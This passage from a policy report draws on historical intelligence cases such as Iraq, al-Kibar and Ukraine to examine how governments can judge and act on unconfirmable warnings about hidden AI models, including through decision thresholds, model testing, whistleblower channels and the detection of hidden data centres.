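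Suppose the agencies thought before the inspections that there was a 90% chance of large hidden stocks. If four months of inspections had a 60% chance of finding such stocks, finding nothing should have lowered the agencies' estimate to 78%. If Iraq was so good at hiding things that the inspections had only a 10% chance, the estimate should have fallen only to 89%. The agencies' belief in Iraqi deception therefore meant that finding nothing could barely change their main judgment. The results on the tubes and the Niger documents deserved more weight, because the IAEA had tested the evidence for the nuclear judgment itself and most of it had failed.

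### How much better analysis would have changed

The Senate committee found that most of the estimate's major judgments were "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). In Britain, the Butler Review of July 2004 concluded that the government's public dossier on Iraq went to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making its weaknesses clear. British analysts did not make all the same errors as the Americans. They had cautioned that no definitive intelligence linked the tubes to a nuclear programme. The Butler Review also defended the British statement about uranium from Africa as well founded, because it rested on intelligence other than the forged documents. The Iraq Survey Group, however, found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991.

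Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who led a team that studied the failure, argued that better analysis would have done more to lower the agencies' confidence than to change their conclusions. Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors, and most foreign intelligence services also thought he still had banned weapons. A careful analyst in 2002 would have found it hard to conclude that he had none.

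The WMD Commission largely agreed. Without Curveball and the trucks, the agencies would probably have returned to their late-1990s view that Iraq *could* have biological weapons and might have 10 to 100 tons of chemical agents. That view would still have been wrong, but it would have shown readers how little the agencies knew. Jervis's argument is weakest on the tubes, because the United States already had the facts needed to determine their purpose, and a fair reading of those facts would have reversed the agencies' conclusion.

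### The building at al-Kibar

American intelligence about Syria was also vague for years. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, given to journalists on 24 April 2008, describes how it improved. American officials had seen contacts between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians going back to about 1997, and by 2003 they thought these were probably about nuclear work. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in eastern Syria. They searched satellite images and found a large building near the Euphrates, at a site they called al-Kibar, but could not tell what it was for. They could see no cooling system, large ventilation equipment or heavy electrical supply.

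In the spring of 2007, intelligence officials obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the suspected reactor building in Syria during its construction. The officials would not say who had taken them. To establish that the photographs showed the right place, analysts first traced features from one picture to the next, from a crawlspace to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, until they reached a duct that satellites could also see, and they found that every window, door and hole matched.

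The interior photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel with rows of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel, arranged much like those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years. The Syrians had later added thin walls and a false roof, which hid an outline similar to Yongbyon's. This concealment was more informative than Iraq's general obstruction because it hid the shape that would have identified the building as a reactor. When Jeffrey Lewis, an outside expert who had been following the case, heard about the photographs, he wrote "finally, some evidence" in Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).

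The intelligence officials split the case into four judgments and graded each one.

| What they told the president | Confidence at the time of the strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs from inside, matched to satellite pictures |
| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear matters | High | A decade of contacts |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher later | Similar design, visits and a cargo shipment |
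| Syria wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons | Low | No other sensible use, but no sign of the rest of a weapons programme |

The officials also believed the last judgment, that the reactor was for weapons. It had no power lines, so it was not for electricity, and they thought it poorly suited to research. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that they gave little detail about research, saying only that Syria already had better facilities. But a bomb also requires a warhead and a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. The officials had found no such plant near al-Kibar and no work on a warhead, and they could not say publicly where the reactor's uranium fuel would have come from.

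The grading confused some of the journalists. One asked whether the Americans had told Israel they had "low confidence it was for weapons". An official replied that the grade described the amount of evidence and did not mean that he was less sure. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, the White House said it had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but gave no confidence level. The two statements are consistent, but someone who read only one could get a very different impression from someone who read only the other.

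### Why Washington held back and Israel attacked

American officials considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable its reactor. President Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. The agencies had only low confidence that it did. After Iraq, a president would also have had trouble persuading Congress and allied governments to support a war over another disputed weapons programme.

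Israel had much the same intelligence but considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, so it was less willing to risk waiting. It also had little time, because bombing the reactor after it had started could have spread radioactive material. In early August 2007 Syria finished the pipeline for cooling water from the river. American analysts then saw nothing left to build before the reactor could start, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. According to the American officials, Israel neither asked for nor received their approval.

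Syria denied that the building was nuclear. It worked at night and under tarpaulins to remove equipment, blew up the remains on 10 October and buried them. The demolition briefly exposed the thick concrete structures inside, which matched the earlier photographs.

When the Americans released their evidence in 2008, ElBaradei said the IAEA would investigate whether it was true and that Syria had a duty to report even a planned nuclear facility, VOA reported. Inspectors visited in June and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these had come from Israeli munitions, which the agency considered unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the next month its board referred Syria to the Security Council. The agency did not find that Syria had been building nuclear weapons.

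## How to act on a warning that cannot be confirmed

The American and Israeli governments had much the same intelligence about the building at al-Kibar in 2007, but only Israel attacked it. Israel expected to lose far more if the reactor started, so it needed less certainty before acting. A government warned about a hidden AI model faces a similar choice. It may never learn whether the warning is true, but it still has to decide which responses are justified.

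### A threshold for action

The basic rule compares the probability *p* that the threat is real, the cost *C* of a measure, and the loss *L* that the measure would prevent if the threat is real. On average, the measure is worthwhile when

$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the warning is that a foreign company has a secret model that can break into power grids. Patching the grid's software would cost 2 and prevent a loss of 40 if the model exists, so it is worthwhile above 2/40, or 5%. Sanctions would cost 30 in lost trade and retaliation and prevent a loss of 50, so they are worthwhile only above 60%. (The units might be billions of dollars. These numbers and those in the later examples are invented.)

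In the earlier example, a delayed release raised the probability of a dangerous model to 18%, and a passed test raised it to 83%.

| Probability that the threat is real | Average net benefit of patching | Average net benefit of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −0.8 | −28.5 |
| 18% | 5.2 | −21 |
| 83% | 31.2 | 11.5 |

An official can therefore think a warning is very unlikely to be true and still be right to order the patches.

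The loss *L* is only the damage that the measure would prevent, which may be much less than the damage the model could do. Measures also overlap. Once the grid's operators have patched their software, sanctions might prevent a further loss of only 35, which raises the threshold for sanctions to 86%. Patching also stops criminals who use ordinary models. If that saves 1 whether or not the warning is true, the threshold for patching falls from 5% to 2.5%.

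A measure may pass the test and still be worth postponing. At a probability of 65%, immediate sanctions have an average net benefit of 0.65 × 50 − 30, or 2.5. Suppose testers could find out for certain within a month whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the preventable loss to 45. A government that waited and imposed sanctions only on a real threat would gain an average of 0.65 × (45 − 30), or 9.75. The same delay would do more harm than good for patching, because patching costs so little.

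### Objections to the rule

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a decision often doesn't depend on their exact values. If patching costs 1 to 4 and prevents losses of 20 to 80, its threshold is between about 1% and 20%. If sanctions cost 20 to 40 and prevent losses of 40 to 60, their threshold is between 33% and 100%. An official who puts the probability at 25% should patch and hold off on sanctions wherever the true values fall in these ranges. At 50%, the case for sanctions depends on the values, so a better estimate of their cost would be worth seeking.

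A more serious problem is that an extreme potential loss seems to justify any measure. If a measure costing 30 would prevent a loss of a million, it passes the test at a probability of 0.003%, a threshold almost any rumour could meet. The fear of a German atomic bomb had something of this effect on General Groves. But few measures would reliably prevent a catastrophe, and some could cause one. An attack on a nuclear power's data centre might start a war, so an official who counts the tiny chance that the model causes a disaster must also count the chance that the attack does. Cheap measures may also remove much of the danger already.

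RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind recent shocks, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases. This is a good reason to prepare plans, which takes few resources, but it does not justify carrying out the most drastic one on weak evidence.

Acting on a false warning can also start a race, as when the American bomb programme prompted a Soviet crash programme. Experts disagree about how much weight to give this danger. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AI reaches human-level generality or from the race itself.

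The rule can count this risk as a harm. Suppose sanctions on an innocent rival have a 20% chance of starting a race that does 100 units of harm. That adds 20 units to the harm of a false alarm and raises the threshold for sanctions from 60% to 71%. A rival that is already racing has less room to speed up, so the reaction matters most when the warning is wrong. Patching threatens nobody, so its threshold does not change.

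### Responses ranked by cost and reversibility

| Response | Cost if the warning is false | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Staff time and some outages, but the fixes stop other attackers | Rarely needs to |
| Quiet collection | Money, and less attention to other targets | Yes, unless the other side discovers it |
| Private questions to the other government | Reveals what the government suspects | No, but the harm is usually small |
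| Publication | Lost sources, public alarm and damaged credibility | No |
| Export controls | Lost sales and new foreign competitors | In law, though customers may not return |
| Sanctions | Lost trade and retaliation | Partly |
| Sabotage or force | Deaths, and possibly war | No |

Most of what the Five Eyes agencies recommended in June 2026 belongs in the first row, and company boards could do it without knowing who might attack them. The next step is often to collect more intelligence quietly, because the findings may make the warning likely or unlikely enough for governments to decide on the more expensive measures.

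Private questions rarely produce a confession. When Britain and the United States protested in 1990, Soviet officials denied having biological weapons, but the protest led to visits to Soviet facilities in January 1991. A question works best when the answer can be checked. Asking "Did this company train a model at this site in March?" commits the other government to a more specific answer than asking "Do you have a dangerous model?", but it also reveals more about what the questioner knows.

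Export controls affect companies that have done nothing wrong, and rivals adapt to them. Axios noted that the Tokyo company Sakana AI was advertising frontier capability "without the risk of export controls" from a system that switches between public models. Enforcement also has gaps. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, reported that new US Commerce Department guidance would let firms that had bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep operating it until further notice. A control with such gaps still imposes costs on American sellers but prevents less of the loss, so the threshold for using it rises.

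Force is less useful against a model than against a reactor. Even a model as big as MiniMax's M4 would fit on a single large disk. Destroying a data centre would slow its owner's use of the model and the training of a successor, but a copy could survive elsewhere.

### What publication achieved and cost before the invasion of Ukraine

American and British officials published an unusual amount of intelligence before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. They had first tried a private approach. In early November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow to tell Russian leaders that Washington had seen their preparations. The build-up continued, and the two governments began to release what they knew:

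- On 3 December the *Washington Post* reported on an unclassified American document with satellite photographs, which projected an offensive involving up to 175,000 troops early in 2022.
- On 14 January American officials said Russia had placed operatives in eastern Ukraine to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukrainians.
- On 22 January the British Foreign Office named Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian member of parliament, as Moscow's possible choice to lead a puppet government.
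- On 3 February American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and with actors playing mourners.
- On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade.

Many informed people were sceptical. The chief of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later explained that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. This was a reasonable argument about Russia's interests, but it assumed that Putin saw the cost the same way. Murayev ridiculed the British claim and noted that Russia had banned him. When a reporter pressed the State Department for evidence of the planned film, it offered little beyond the assertion itself. People also remembered Iraq, as the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged at the UN Security Council a week before the invasion.

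Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy. He had to weigh harms that Washington did not face. That August he told the *Washington Post* that openly preparing the public for war would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month. Publishing the warnings also risked exposing sources, and outsiders cannot tell whether Russia found any.

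The invasion proved the main warning right. It did not confirm the claims about Murayev or the film, and American analysts were badly wrong to expect Kyiv to fall within days. The releases did not stop Putin, but they probably made Russia's pretexts less believable and helped allies prepare sanctions, though it is hard to tell how much the allies would have done anyway. If Putin had called off the attack because of the releases, many people would have remembered the warning as a false alarm.

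A public warning about a hidden AI model would be harder to check than one about Russian troops. Newspapers could buy their own satellite pictures of the troops, and everyone would know within weeks whether the forecast was right, but no photograph can show what a model can do. A government would do better to publish technical traces of an attack that it thinks the model carried out, because outside experts could examine them and defenders could use them even if the attribution was wrong.

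### Procedures that improve judgment

Recorded dissents can preserve information that the main judgment leaves out, as the State Department's did on Iraq's nuclear programme and the Army's did on Soviet missiles. But the Air Force also dissented on the missiles for years and was further from the truth than anyone. A recorded dissent is useful mainly because it shows readers which assumption the experts dispute. This works only if agencies record their doubts, and the Energy Department kept its wider doubts about Iraq to itself.

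Competing teams can expose assumptions too, but they work badly when the organisers choose members for their conclusions, as they did with Team B. A fairer design would give both teams the same raw reports and ask each for a probability, its most doubtful assumption and the evidence it would expect to see if it were wrong.

Analysts can also state in advance what would change their minds. In 1959 the Hyland panel saw fewer Soviet missile tests than it had expected but hardly changed its forecast. If the members had agreed beforehand to halve the forecast if they saw fewer than 20 tests, they would have found it harder to keep the old number. A team studying a Chinese laboratory could write down how much it would lower its estimate if the laboratory's public release were weak, or if a year passed without any sign of the suspected model in real attacks.

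Allied reviewers bring different sources and habits of thought. The British were right to doubt that Germany was close to an atomic bomb in the Second World War, but France was wrong to doubt that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022. Reviewers who see only a finished summary can add little, and if they repeat its conclusion, their agreement may be mistaken for independent confirmation.

Experiments give only partial support to such procedures. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts list rival explanations and compare every piece of evidence with each. Analysts trained in the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. However, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

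From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments with thousands of volunteers. Brief training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and people working in teams did better than people working alone. These results are encouraging, but the questions had clear answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An analyst of secret models may wait many years to find out whether a judgment was wrong.

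Leaders can practise the decision as well as the analysis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants first see reports from US intelligence agencies about an AI crisis. A simulated national security adviser then leads them towards a recommendation for the president. RAND ran this scenario six times. Such exercises can show officials which facts they would want before deciding, while there is still time to collect them.

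### Testing new models within days

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. When the think tank made the proposal in June, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after release and after the technical work was complete, so testing did not cause much of the delay. According to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu, the reviews would cover jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) and the hijacking of AI agents.

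CNAS also wants the Energy Department to run classified adversarial tests, and the State Department to hold monthly meetings about Chinese AI with a core group of allies. It argues for measuring a model's absolute capabilities instead of how far it trails American models. This suits the threshold rule, because the loss from a model that can hack a hospital doesn't depend on whether an American model is better at it.

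Testing can provide results that a developer leaves out. Zhipu reported no results on hacking benchmarks for GLM-5.2. CAISI ran the tests itself and found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model when it was released, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 but well below those of the strongest closed American models.

Three days is enough to run standard benchmarks but not to find the best prompts and tools or to retrain the model on hacking material. In a first report, evaluators should therefore express little confidence in findings about what the model *cannot* do, and should commit to a fuller report later. The proposal also depends on a release, so it provides no way to examine an undisclosed model directly.

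Rapid tests could still help with undisclosed models by providing the base rate that analysts lack. Before each Chinese release, an agency could record how capable it expects the model to be, then compare that forecast with the test results. After twenty releases, it would know whether its estimates from chip purchases and hiring tend to be too high or too low. The record would be well worth having, even though it would not cover models that Beijing keeps secret for good.

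### Channels for insiders

Insiders can reveal information that outside tests cannot reach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. The model for rewarding them is an American programme for reporting financial crime, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

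These incentives need careful design, because Curveball invented his story while seeking asylum. The financial programme discourages false reports by paying only after the authorities have collected a penalty, but nobody would collect a fine from a secret foreign laboratory. A government could instead tie the reward to something it can check, such as an internal log, a working exploit or the location of a building.

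The number of possible informants is fairly small. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI. If a covert project employs 500 of them and each has a 0.1% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, within a year and 63% within two. But this calculation assumes that employees decide independently, and colleagues under the same guard do not. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, was huge, but it had existed for more than 15 years before Pasechnik defected.

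AI may change how well human spying works. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important by making technical collection cheap, flooding analysts with false information and perhaps weakening secure communications. It also warns that hostile services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their agents.

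### Finding hidden chips and data centres

Public researchers can already find large AI sites. Epoch AI, a research group, combines news, satellite images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. Company statements alone are unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with announcements for sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and found that the two did not match.

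*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how sites become harder to detect as they get smaller. It measures size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
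| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software for recognising data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 MW and missed only four smaller ones. But nobody had tried to hide those sites. They concluded that, if developers deliberately concealed their sites, outsiders could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Even a site near the limit of reliable detection could train a serious model. At the speed that DeepSeek measured on its own chips, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days would supply about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the training compute of DeepSeek's V3.

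A government might also build somewhere unusual. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes an underwater centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents as technically feasible, though large training runs need hands-on repairs that would be extremely difficult there. Repair crews might reveal the site, and underwater microphones could be used to listen for it. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain but would still need electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW and note that military reactors like those on aircraft carriers might supply it off the grid.

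Electricity records, if the inspector can trust them, can reveal much smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a covert developer who splits training among groups of 16 chips. Each group draws about 26 kW around the clock, roughly as much as 20 American homes. A group on its own meter would stand out from a business that closes at night. Utilities have caught similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year at up to 4,000 sites. The power company cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers' meters recorded.

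A careful evader would hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. If there are *N* businesses large enough, *k* of them hide chips, and inspectors visit *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one group is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{k}$$

Parshall counted roughly 235,000 suitable sites in the United States and calculated how many visits would give a 95% chance of success within two years.

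| Training compute (FLOP) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more hiding places. A rich country could manage these numbers, since American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But a run the size of V3's would need only about five sites, and the same formula gives about 53,000 visits a year. The figures also assume that every visit to a site used for the run detects it and that small groups don't hide in very large businesses. Without the second assumption, the middle figure rises to 6,748.

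This method suits a government looking for a private developer on its own territory. It would help Washington much less against a project run by the Chinese state, which could control the meters and refuse the visits.

### How long a covert project could stay hidden

Parshall's two years is a target for inspectors, not an estimate of how long they would take. It comes from the longest training run worth starting, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake anything longer. Parshall put this limit at about 740 days under a treaty that slowed progress. At today's rates of progress it would be about four and a half months, so inspectors would have far less time without a treaty.

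In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to a supplement quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (with 80% confidence) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. A government cannot work out from these figures how long a secret model would probably stay secret.

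Small experiments would be the hardest to find. Scher cites research showing that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from work with fewer than 8 H100 equivalents. A covert team could develop ideas on equipment that nobody could reliably detect and use a large site only for the final training run.

### Mutual inspection

Two governments could instead agree to open their data centres to each other. Nuclear inspections offer a partial model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the accounts, and other methods help detect undeclared sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware and a data centre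 that both sides trust to check records without revealing secrets.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Engineers have not settled the design. Cankaya published *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* as a working draft, partly so that specialists could point out its mistakes.

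Hardware in declared centres would not reveal undeclared ones, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) combines it with suppliers' records, checks on personnel and inspections of suspect sites. The personnel checks could still work against a project spread over many small sites, because it would need many accomplices. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no country has ever used it. Such a right may deter some cheating, but its existence doesn't show that a great power would admit inspectors to its most secret laboratory.

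Inspection deters cheating only if the cheater has enough to lose. In Parshall's formula, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being caught is less than the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty. A government that expected to gain 90 from a secret model and face a penalty of 10 if caught would cheat unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least 90%.

The National Institute for Public Policy is sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability unsuited to arms control based on counting and limiting weapons, and that China, being behind, gains if everyone else slows down. The objection is strong against a treaty that treats chips as a permanent measure of danger, since better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. It is weaker against a modest agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which would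 limit nobody's progress.

Even that agreement would expose secrets. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, though neither number was based on seismology. Inspections could tell a bomb from an earthquake, but they could also serve as cover for spying, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Records from an AI data centre could similarly reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites do military work. A government that fears this will share less, which will make its rival less sure of compliance and lead it to ask for more access.

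Daley also points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. Monitoring would have to work during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. Scientists spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests before the 1996 test ban treaty adopted them. AI is moving too fast for that, so Daley suggests that laboratories, chip makers and government agencies in each country, without waiting for a treaty, separately begin testing what their instruments can detect and what secrets those instruments give away.
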